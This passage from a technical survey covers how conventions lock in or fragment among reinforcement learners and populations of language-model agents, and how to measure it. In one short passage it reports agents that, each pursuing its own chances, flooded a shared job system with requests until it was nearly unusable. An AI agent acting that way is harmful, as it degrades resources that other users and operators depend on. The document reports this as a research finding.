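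Plasticity injection adds new capacity while keeping the old. KNIFE, a method by Liu and colleagues, replaces each stagnant neuron with three: a frozen copy of the original, a new trainable neuron, and a frozen copy of the new neuron with its output negated. The last two cancel out at first, so the network's output does not change until the trainable neuron starts to learn. The procedure therefore preserves the existing convention, and the agent will leave it only if its rewards favour doing so.

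In the two-convention game, the effect of a reset depends on how many agents are reset at once. (This is a calculation, not a published result.) In the earlier example, a match on A gives a reward of 10 and a match on B gives 12. If a large population is locked into A and an operator resets one agent, its partners still choose A, so it learns A again. Even if the operator reset every agent this way, one after another, until no network retained any of its original training, the population would still follow A.

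If the operator resets a share f of the population at the same time, these agents initially choose at random and the share of A falls to 1 − f/2. B then becomes the better choice only if

12 × f/2 > 10 × (1 − f/2), which means f > 10/11.

The operator would thus have to reset about 91% of the agents at once. If the operator resets the whole population, B's average payoff is 6 and A's is 5, so the agents move to B. But in the Stag Hunt, the same procedure would move a population that hunts stag back to hunting hare.

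Stored experience can also undo a full reset. If the agents keep their replay buffers, they first train on old meetings in which their partners chose A, and may return to A before they have collected enough new experience. Agents that share a policy network cannot be reset one at a time, because any reset affects the whole team.

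## What populations of language-model agents show about group size

Researchers also study conventions with agents built on large language models, and some have varied group size directly. Unlike reinforcement learners, these agents usually keep the same network weights throughout an experiment. They adapt through their prompts, which list their most recent encounters before each choice. If the list holds five encounters, older ones have no effect. The agent has no Q-values to correct and no learning rate, and its network cannot lose plasticity because it isn't being trained.

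The agents also see what their partners chose, which independent learners do not. If an agent chooses A and its partner chooses B, an independent learner finds out only that A failed, whereas an agent that sees its partner's choice can try B next. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that the choices of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fitted fictitious play better than a rule based on the agent's own past rewards. In fictitious play, an agent expects its partners to act as they recently did and responds to that. Language-model populations are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself, though they can be used to test how chance, contact and group size shape conventions.

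### From three agents to ten thousand

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of group size. Its agents play the naming game. At each step, two randomly drawn agents simultaneously choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word, whichever it is, and lose 50 if they choose different words. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt does not mention the rest of the population.

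Calling a language model for every choice in a population of 10,000 would take far too much computation. Each encounter has only four possible outcomes because each of the two agents chooses one of two words. A memory of up to five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. For each state, the researchers recorded in a table the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. The simulated agents then used these probabilities to choose words at random. Experiments that called the models directly agreed closely with these simulations.

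Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) on eleven word pairs. Every agent in a population used the same model. In all cases, larger populations were more predictable. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the pair "White" and "African". An agent with no history chooses each word about equally often.

| Number of agents (N) | Share of consensus runs that ended on "African" |
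|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

A simple calculation illustrates how size can have this effect, although the real process is more complicated. Suppose every agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin, and "African" prevails whenever at least 45% of these choices favour it. The word then prevails in 62% of runs with ten agents, 86% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. Its slight advantage is the same at every size, but chance outweighs it more often in smaller populations.

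In the experiments, the advantage comes from how the model responds to a mixed history, and it may differ from the preference of an agent with no history. For the pair "her" and "his", for example, the four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but populations of 24 agents converged on "her" with Qwen and Phi and on "his" with GPT-4o and Llama. A population can even reverse the initial preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay", which a test with five agents would have missed.

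The population size at which the outcome becomes certain also varies widely. Two agents are enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while Qwen populations of up to about 10,000 agents can still settle on either "Black" or "White".

### Why the outcome becomes certain

To explain the large populations, Flint and colleagues track the share of agents in each memory state:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

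Here x_k is the share of agents in state k. Every encounter changes an agent's memory, so agents keep leaving state k, which gives the term −x_k. The double sum counts the agents entering state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then moves to state k. Suppose an agent remembers five matches on A, chooses A again and meets a partner who chooses B. It forgets the oldest match and remembers four matches and a mismatch.

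This is a mean-field equation, which describes an infinitely large population where chance averages out, so N does not appear in it. A smaller population follows the same path on average, but random fluctuations can make it deviate.

Each consensus is a stable or unstable resting point of the equation. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word is stable or both words are, and this affects how rigid a consensus is. If only the favoured word is stable, a population that has settled on the other word will leave it after a small disturbance. If both are stable, a large population that starts without any history still always reaches the favoured word, but one that an operator had started on the other word would probably stay there.

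These results show that a population can reliably select a convention for reasons unrelated to reward. They do not show lock-in, because both words give the same reward. If the disfavoured word gave a slightly higher reward, a large population might just as reliably settle on the other, worse word, but the experiments did not vary the rewards in this way.

Large Llama populations did not always reach consensus. With "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, so the population moves away from either one and keeps using both words. With "old" and "young", one state is unstable and the other is only weakly stable or unstable, and large populations also stayed mixed. This is a form of fragmentation without separate camps, since both words persist even though any agent can meet any other.

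Smaller Llama populations did reach consensus on these pairs. They fluctuate more, so all the agents can end up on the same word by chance. The stopping rule may also contribute, because it counts a run as converged once at least 98% of the last 3N meetings have succeeded. With three agents, this means nine successes in a row. If 90% of meetings succeed, a three-agent population would have a 39% chance of passing at any given moment. With 100 agents, 294 of the last 300 meetings must succeed, which would almost never happen at the same success rate.

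Every agent can meet every other, so adding agents also raises the degree (the number of possible partners each agent has). Each agent still remembers only five encounters, so it does not learn from a larger sample. But the agents' histories overlap less in a large population, where they mostly meet strangers, than in a group of three, where they keep meeting one another.

The four models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, while the article appeared in August 2026. The main findings held when the researchers changed the payoffs for success and failure, the memory length and the sampling temperature. In an extended version where agents exchanged short justifications, outcomes also became more predictable as groups grew. But the favoured word and the group size at which it always wins differ so much between models that the figures should not be applied to newer ones.

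### Memory and fragmentation on networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert kept the group at 16 agents and varied the network and the agents' memory. Each agent had three neighbours in all eight networks. Paths between agents were short in the four decentralised networks and longer in the four centralised ones, which often also had tight local clusters linked by a few agents. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 rounds, with one meeting per round, so each agent took part in about 200 meetings.

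The table compares the shortest and longest memories. A run counts as settled once the number of conventions in use stays no more than 0.5 above its final level.

| Network | Encounters remembered | Successful meetings at the end | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

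Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks and sped it up in centralised ones. But in centralised networks with long memories, clusters quickly adopted different letters and kept them, so the network as a whole did not settle on one convention. Longer memories left more conventions in use in both types of network, and centralised networks always kept more than decentralised ones.

Some of the apparent speed comes from how the study defines settling, because a group that ends with three conventions has fewer to eliminate than a group that ends with one. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert repeated the analysis with a tolerance that depended on the final number of conventions, memory still had opposite effects in the two types of network.

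High success rates can hide a split between groups that agree locally. A network of 16 agents with three neighbours each has 24 links. If two of those links connect two camps, the other 22 join agents with the same convention, and about 92% of meetings succeed. The centralised networks in the experiment ended with success rates of 89–94%. Agents that bridged different parts of a network did worse than their peers, and the gap was larger when they remembered five or ten encounters than when they remembered two. Like agents at the frontier of a subconvention, they receive conflicting evidence, and a longer memory preserves more of it.

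This is clear evidence of fragmentation, and the early settling suggests that fragmentation can also be hard to escape. The centralised groups with long memories kept their final level of diversity for about 1,400 rounds on average, but it is unknown whether they would have agreed eventually. The result may not be specific to Gemini, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini matched its choices in about 95% and 94% of 240 sampled situations. However, neither model played a whole run, where small differences could accumulate. The experiment also cannot show how the effect depends on the number of agents.

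### Stability against one alternative but not another

How hard it is to replace a convention depends on the alternative. In a second study, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how many committed agents it takes to replace one convention with another, for every pair in sets of eight. They used four smaller or older models, including a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3% could replace one convention with a particular rival, but the reverse change took more than 63%. In another pair, the population abandoned the first convention even when no agents were committed to the second, and no committed group of any size could bring it back.

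These thresholds varied with population size in small groups but levelled off in larger ones, which agrees with the earlier softmax calculation for committed minorities. Once a population is large, its size therefore matters less than which convention is competing with the current one.

A population that would not move directly from one convention to another would sometimes move to a third first, and from there to the second. However, fewer than 10% of the possible two-step routes required a smaller total commitment than the direct change. The availability of a third convention could also lower a threshold even when no committed agent promoted it, much as an inferior action can change the long-run outcome in the older economic models. A population that resists a direct challenge is therefore not necessarily locked in. Since all the conventions gave the same reward, the study measures only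 resistance to change.

### When more agents only add overhead

Most practical systems give language-model agents a task to complete, and the outcome depends on more than whether they agree. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks, five ways of organising agents and three families of models. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, so a team's communication used computation that a single agent could spend on the task.

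The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent performed alone. Once a single agent scored above a certain level, adding more was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of further configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and command-line work. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule, not a general law. In cross-validation, their full model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

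These results mainly show overhead. Teams also amplified errors by an amount that depended on single-agent performance, but we can't tell from a low score whether the agents were stuck in a poor joint behaviour, worked at cross purposes, or spent too much of the budget on coordination. Small teams can lose performance too. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

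Agents can share a task more easily when its parts are largely independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a task in which one agent's miss did not spoil the others' work. The swarm found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token.

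### Contributions that do not fit together

In another experiment, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game, a task in which the agents' contributions depended on one another. Agents submitted changes to the shared code as pull requests, which took effect only once merged. As the swarms grew, the share of merged pull requests fell, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. This is a practical form of fragmentation, since many changes that may have worked alone could not be combined.

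Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding shared work. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. As with rewiring in convention games, the agents avoided conflict without resolving it. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a substantial amount of shared code. The games the agents built were poor in every case, so a high merge rate is not evidence of a good product. Assigning roles or designating a chief executive made little difference.

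All the swarms had the same project and the same amount of time, so the larger ones had more agents per unit of work. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) instead increased the workload with the number of agents. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on questions, code, plans and reasoning tasks.

Venkatesh and Cui treat each intermediate output as a claim that other agents can delegate in part, revise, contradict or merge with other claims. Claims that descend from the same starting point form a cascade. Delegation, revision and contradiction expand a cascade, while merging brings its branches together. In small groups and short cascades, there were 0.21 merges for every expanding step. In groups of 512 agents, the ratio was 0.07 in the largest 1% of cascades. They call this an integration bottleneck.

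The largest cascades grew roughly as N^0.85 and the largest merges as N^0.42. Going from 8 to 512 agents would make the largest cascade about 34 times as large, but the largest merge only about six times as large. The runs with the most intense coordination failed 68% of the time, and the failed ones had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones.

This pattern is close to fragmentation, since many lines of reasoning never come together, but the merge ratio can exaggerate it because a single merge can combine many claims. Joining 100 branches takes about 50 merges if each combines three claims and only 11 if each combines ten. If merges in larger groups typically combine more claims, the ratio can fall without leaving more branches unmerged. The two reported values also differ in both group size and cascade size, so the difference between them is not the effect of N alone.

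An intervention provides better evidence that poor integration does harm. When a cascade had expanded much more than it had merged, the researchers temporarily directed agents to combine its branches. Task success rose by 2% to 12% relative to the baseline, with the smallest gain for question answering in a chain of agents and the largest for planning in densely connected groups. The result does not show that adding agents causes poor integration.

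Early attention also reinforced itself. Venkatesh and Cui model the probability that agents build on claim i as

x_i^β / Σ_j x_j^β

where x_i is the activity the claim has already attracted and β measures how strongly activity attracts more. At β = 1, agents are four times as likely to build on a claim with eight earlier interactions as on a claim with two. The effect strengthened with group size, and in large groups the most active tenth of participating agents did about a third of the work. A weak idea that attracts early attention could become locked in this way, but the study did not test whether agents kept working on an inferior claim after a better one appeared.

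### Agents that are too alike

Copies of the same model often make the same choice even when they would do better to differ. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. The agents, each trying to improve its own chances, sent automated requests up to 30 times per second and together made the system almost unusable. In one run, it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

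Because copies of one model can make correlated errors, as discussed earlier, they might abandon a convention together much sooner than agents that err independently. They might also adopt a bad convention together.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, study the problem in its simplest form. Identical agents choose targets simultaneously and cannot communicate. Some targets count only if exactly one agent selects them, and others only if all the agents do. If the agents follow the same probabilities when choosing among K targets, the chance that N agents all pick different ones is at most

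(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

The limit applies to any model and any temperature. The next table, calculated from this formula, uses four targets per agent for every group. The last column shows how often an agent picks a target that no other agent picks, if choices are spread evenly.

| Agents | Targets | All agents pick different targets | A given agent has its target to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
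| 2 | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 58% | 81% |
| 10 | 40 | 29% | 80% |
| 100 | 400 | 0.0001% | 78% |

Complete success becomes practically impossible in a large group, but group size barely affects the typical agent. An all-or-nothing measure therefore exaggerates the effect of size, as it did in the grid experiments with reinforcement learners.

In the main experiments, two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets. When the agents had to divide the targets and always chose their most probable action, no team succeeded. Both agents picked the same target, collided, revised their choices in the same way, and collided again. Calling one agent the leader and the other the follower did not help. This is closer to lock-in than to fragmentation, because the agents behave identically and their usual way of adapting never stops the collisions. Making their choices more random separated them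 on some steps but made them worse at selecting the same target when the task required it.

Asking each agent to predict the other, an approach known as theory of mind, had a similar drawback. It succeeded in 73% of episodes that required the agents to divide the targets, compared with 41% for a standard method, but it reduced success from 97% to 87% when they had to choose together. Yuan and colleagues instead instruct each agent to work out a division of labour from the shared situation and then take the part that fits its role. Because the agents reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same plan. This instruction raised success to at least 99% in both settings.

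The same instructions helped five agents that harvested a shared resource. The resource lasted for 85% of the game on average, compared with 32% when the agents predicted one another and 27% with the standard method. Similarity therefore hurts when agents copy each other's choices but helps when they need to arrive at the same plan independently. All of these teams ran on one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The resource game also differs from the target game in much more than group size, so the two results do not show how performance changes with N.

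### Agreeing too early

Communication does not guarantee that a group will use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all the agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted. With most Claude models, the groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of episodes, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85%.

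This resembles lock-in within a single decision. The group settles on the answer that its shared evidence supports, and the agents who could correct it either withhold their information or don't press it. One agent could in principle change the outcome here by speaking up, whereas an agent that abandons a convention on its own could not. Every group had four members, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups are more likely to miss what one member knows.

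## How to measure lock-in and fragmentation

Diagnosing lock-in or fragmentation requires several measures, because each one below distinguishes some cases but confuses others. Reward alone is not enough, since agents may earn low reward because they are stuck, divided or still learning, and may earn high reward even when they are divided into groups that rarely meet.

### Success in a divided population

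Suppose 100 agents are split into two equal groups. One group always chooses A, the other always chooses B, and 80% of encounters are between members of the same group. The observed success rate is 0.80. If partners were random instead, each agent would match 49 of the other 99, and the rate would be 0.495.

The observed success rate is the same in a population where every agent chooses A 88.7% of the time and B otherwise, because any two agents match with probability 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80.

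| Measure | Two halves with different conventions | One noisy convention |
|---|---|---|
| Success in usual encounters | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success between random pairs | 0.495 | 0.80 |
| Success within a half | 1 | 0.80 |
| Success across halves | 0 | 0.80 |
| Share of the largest convention | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effective number of conventions | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows need only each agent's usual choice. If p_i is the share of agents whose usual choice is convention i, the share of the largest convention is the highest p_i. This measure ignores how the rest of the population behaves. It is 0.5 if the other half all choose B, and also 0.5 if they are spread evenly over fifty conventions. The effective number of conventions, which ecologists use to count species, tells these cases apart:

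exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

It is 2 in the first case and about 14 in the second. A 90–10 split between two conventions gives 1.4.

The effective number can mislead when calculated from pooled actions. Agents who each choose between two actions by coin toss then score 2, the same as a population split into two equal camps that each stick to one action. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual agents' choices from the pooled entropy before taking the exponential corrects this, so the split population still scores 2 but the coin-tossers score 1. Neither measure depends on who meets whom, so two camps that never meet score the same as two that meet constantly.

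Comparing success within and across groups does take contact into account, but it requires a record of who met whom and a sensible way to group the agents. If a researcher grouped the 100 agents by odd and even serial numbers, and each group contained 25 agents from each half, both rates would be about 0.80 and would not show the split. Testing random pairs avoids this problem. With a sample of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the estimated success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, however large the population. The agents should not learn during the test, because contact between the camps might change them.

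### The cross-play matrix

Cross-play extends this idea to agents that trained separately. A researcher trains the same algorithm S times with different random seeds, then pairs agents from different runs. If J_ij is the average return when run i supplies the first player and run j the second, then

self-play = (1/S) Σ J_ii

cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ J_ij, summed over i ≠ j

The gap between the two shows how much the agents depend on conventions that their own run happened to settle on.

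Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which concerns agents that must cooperate with strangers immediately. In their lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together learn to match on one of the nine and earn 1. Two agents from separate runs have a one in nine chance of pulling the same lever, so they earn about 0.11 on average. With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out.

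Other-Play makes agents find such choices by training them to maximise

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a habit of pulling one of them no longer pays during training. The method needs to know in advance which relabellings are harmless.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents per method, with different seeds and network designs. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffled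 the colours during training, raised the cross-play average to 15.32. Adding a side task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores hardly changed, so measuring them alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

Training ordinary IPPO agents with a larger entropy coefficient is much simpler and now does better. The coefficient rewards varied action choices, so it plays a similar role to the exploration rate. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used this method in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. After training, their agents always took their most probable action. The table compares a low coefficient (0.01) with a higher one (0.05, or 0.08 for five players).

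| Players | Self-play, low | Cross-play, low | Self-play, higher | Cross-play, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low coefficient, cross-play scores collapse as players are added, while self-play scores stay near 24. But cross-play is a harder test with more players because each agent comes from a different training run. A two-player game needs one pair of runs to be compatible, while a five-player game needs ten. If each pair were compatible 63% of the time, which is roughly the ratio of the two-player scores, then all the pairs among three runs would be compatible 25% of the time, and all the pairs among five runs only 1% of the time. The collapse is therefore not evidence that larger teams form more arbitrary conventions. The four- and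 five-player figures also rest on only four and five training runs respectively, just enough to fill the seats once.

Cross-play scores for more than two players also depend on the make-up of the team. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) points out that a three-player test can use three independently trained agents, or two copies of one agent and a third trained independently, and found the first more challenging. A score from such a test means little unless the researchers also report which agents were on each team.

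A small gap is not necessarily good either. Forkel and colleagues prove that, above some entropy coefficient, an idealised form of policy-gradient learning always reaches the same joint policy, so self-play and cross-play scores are equal. That policy can be poor, as with the guarantees for high exploration. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the coefficient was so high that agents could no longer learn effectively. Agents that act by tossing a coin also have no gap. Researchers should therefore report both the self-play and cross-play scores, not just the difference.

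Pairing agents from different seeds might also be too easy a test, since independent developers would write different code. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another. Seeds seem to be a fair substitute for independent code when comparing competent versions of one algorithm in one game.

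Wolski and colleagues also warn against using too few seeds. In one version, three of the eight runs were much weaker than the others. In a full matrix, those three would affect 36 of the 56 cross-play entries, or 64%. They therefore estimate uncertainty from a set of pairings in which each run appears only once per version.

Averages can also hide which runs are compatible. If five of ten runs settle on A and five on B, 44% of the pairs from different runs match. The average would be the same if every pair matched 44% of the time, but the compatibility matrix divides into two clear blocks only in the first case.

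The largest limitation of cross-play as a measure of fragmentation is that it normally compares separate populations. A gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows that an algorithm picks arbitrary conventions, but each population may still be perfectly united. To test a single population, the rows and columns of the cross-play matrix should be its own agents or groups. Partners trained by another algorithm make the test stricter. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes such pairings under the name "held-out cross-play" and also counts how often agents block each other per delivery, which helps to locate the failure.

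### When coordination means taking turns

In some tasks, agents should alternate instead of matching. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Coordination Gap* with their Honey-Jar Game, in which n agents compete for one resource each episode. An agent that reaches it alone earns 100. If several but not all arrive together, each earns a small fixed amount, and if all do, nobody earns anything. The ideal is perfect alternation, in which each agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes.

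Two common measures are efficiency, which divides the total reward by the most the agents could have earned, and fairness, which divides the fewest wins of any agent by the most. Neither depends on the order of the wins. If five agents each win 200 episodes in a row, both measures equal 1, although each agent goes 800 episodes without a win.

Fairness also becomes less informative as n grows, because it compares only the two agents at the extremes. The version that Papadopoulos and colleagues examine leaves out agents that never win, since a single excluded agent would otherwise reduce the ratio to zero. If two of ten agents take turns and the other eight never win, efficiency and fairness are again both 1.

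The proposed alternation metrics look at every window of n consecutive episodes. The main one, CALT, gives each window the score

[ Σ (n − Y) / (n(n − 1)) ] × (f/τ)²

and averages over all windows. Y is the number of agents that reach the resource in an episode, f is the number of different agents that reach it during the window, and τ is the total number of arrivals. The first factor penalises ties and the second penalises repeat winners. Perfect alternation scores 1. The five agents with long winning streaks score about 0.04, as do the two that shut out the other eight.

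These scores are easier to interpret when converted to an equivalent number of perfectly alternating agents, n√CALT. The five agents with long streaks are equivalent to one alternating agent, and the ten agents with eight excluded are equivalent to two. The calculation needs only a record of which agents arrived in each episode. The measure assumes that short waits matter, which is reasonable for robots sharing a charger but not for every task.

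Papadopoulos and colleagues compared independent Q-learners with agents that acted at random. The table shows results for the learners that could see who had won the previous episode and that received the smaller of two penalties for ties. The corresponding values for random agents follow from the reported scores.

| Agents | CALT, learners | CALT, random | Equivalent agents, learners | Equivalent agents, random |
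|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The learners took turns less well than random agents at every group size. Yet with five agents, they scored 0.96 on a version of fairness based on total rewards. Random agents' scores on the usual win-based measure were also high, at 0.97 with two agents and 0.85 with ten.

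Another version of the learners saw only the agents' current positions, and its results are harder to interpret. Every episode starts from the same positions, so fixed deterministic policies based on position alone would produce the same winner every time. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that these learners could also represent perfect turn-taking, but their failure to take turns is partly due to what they could observe, a limit that did not apply to the learners in the table.

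### Behavioural diversity

Diversity measures compare what agents would do in the same situation. They therefore need access to the agents' policies and not just a record of results. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) propose *System Neural Diversity*, the average difference between all pairs of agents. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) gives it in the form

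2 / (n(n − 1)|O|) × Σ_i<j Σ_o W(π_i(o), π_j(o))

where O is a set of sampled observations and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another. For two agents that always steer by fixed amounts, W is simply the difference between those amounts.

Suppose half of 100 robots pass others on the left and half on the right, and the two groups' steering differs by 1. Of the 4,950 pairs of robots, 2,500 combine a left-passer with a right-passer, so the diversity, averaged over all pairs, is about 0.505. The diversity would be the same if half the robots carried boxes and half scouted ahead, and their actions also differed by 1, so this measure can't distinguish a fragmented team from one that has divided its work.

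Low diversity is also ambiguous, since it can mean that all the agents follow one good convention or that they all head for the same target and collide. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) shows that, in task allocation, the curvature of the reward function determines whether a varied team can earn more than a uniform one. A diversity score therefore needs to be reported with a measure of reward and, ideally, a test of whether making the agents more alike would help.

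The choice of observations can also hide a split. If the robots differ only when they meet in a corridor, and corridor meetings make up 1% of the sample, the score falls from 0.505 to 0.005. Researchers should therefore calculate the score separately for situations where agents have to coordinate.

Diversity measures differ in how team size affects them. Bettini and colleagues designed their measure to fall when more agents share the same behaviour, so a team of one left-passer and one right-passer scores 1, while a team with fifty of each scores 0.505. Hierarchic social entropy, an older measure from robotics, gives both teams the same score. It groups agents at every level of similarity and adds up the entropy of the groups. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) adapts hierarchic social entropy to groups of language models, and likewise warns that diversity is not always desirable.

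Measuring diversity can reveal resilience that reward misses. When Bettini and colleagues repeatedly disturbed a task during training, the diversity measure detected skills the agents had developed to cope with the disturbances, even though task performance did not reflect them. These skills might help a population abandon an outdated behaviour, but researchers would need to test whether the agents would use them that way.

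### Whether learning has settled

The error-variance stability index and the dormancy ratio from earlier sections describe prediction errors and neurons, not what the joint policy does over time. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) follow the policies more directly by recording all the agents' learned parameters, θ, after each update, discarding the early part of training, and studying the remaining path.

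| Diagnostic | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Size (Frobenius norm) of the covariance matrix of θ | Low values suggest a fixed point |
| Lyapunov exponent | Average growth rate of the logarithm of the distance between two paths that start close together | Negative for convergence, near zero for cycles, positive for chaos |
| Recurrence plot | Marks every pair of times at which θ was nearly the same | Regular diagonal lines suggest cycles |
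| Correlation dimension (D) | The share of pairs of points closer than r grows as r^D | About 0 for a fixed point, 1 for a cycle, a fraction above 1 for chaos |

The method works with neural networks and keeps the randomness of real training, which the continuous equations for Q-learning average out. It can also show how much settings such as the discount factor affect the outcome. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, two deep Q-learners cycled when they kept exploring a little but settled when they stopped exploring completely. Learning can therefore look settled only because the agents have stopped exploring.

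These measurements are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret an exponent near zero and a dimension of 0.438 as a stable fixed point in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they interpret an exponent near zero and a dimension of 0.441 as a noisy cycle in a task where three agents must cover separate landmarks. The spread was larger in the second task (0.956 compared with 0.102), but spread also depends on how many parameters there are and what they represent. If 100 times as many parameters varied independently by the same amount, the spread would be ten times as large. The experiments had only two or three agents, and the researchers acknowledge that very large systems would be computationally demanding.

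None of the four diagnostics shows whether the agents have settled on a good joint behaviour or a poor one.

### Testing for lock-in

A locked-in population and a healthy one can look identical until conditions change. Suppose two populations of 100 agents have settled on convention A, where a match pays 10. In one, agents can meet anyone. In the other, they form a ring and meet only their two neighbours. In both, every meeting succeeds, the effective number of conventions is 1 and no policy changes. Then a match on B starts to pay 12. If agents choose whatever currently pays best, 46 agents in the mixed population must switch to B by mistake before B becomes the better choice. On the ring, as in the earlier example, two adjacent mistakes are enough.

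Three tests can reveal the difference. They are proposals based on the mechanisms in earlier sections, not an established protocol. Each should start from saved copies of the same settled population, so that researchers can repeat it with different disturbances.

**Recovery time after a payoff change.** The experimenter changes the payoffs so that a different joint behaviour, B, becomes better than the current one, then counts the updates per agent until, say, 90% of the population has adopted B. For comparison, a new population trains on the changed payoffs from the start. If the new population finds B quickly and the old one doesn't, the old population's history is slowing it down. If neither finds B, the task may simply be too hard for the algorithm. Repeating the test with larger improvements shows how much better B has to be before the population switches. If the population hasn't switched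 when the experiment ends, its recovery time is longer than the experiment, but it might still recover with more training.

This test needs to be paired with a second one, in which the payoffs stay the same but some agents briefly act at random. A healthy population returns to its convention after the noise. A population that switches conventions whenever a few agents make mistakes would pass the payoff test, but its coordination would be fragile.

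The experimenter replaces a growing share of the population with **committed agents**, which always choose B, and records the share at which most of the remaining learners switch to B. In a large mixed population without exploration, this share is a/(a + b), where a is the payoff of the current convention and b is the payoff of the new one. If B's payoff is twice A's, switching from A to B requires a third of the population to be committed, as calculated earlier, and switching back requires two thirds. Exploration can lower both shares considerably.

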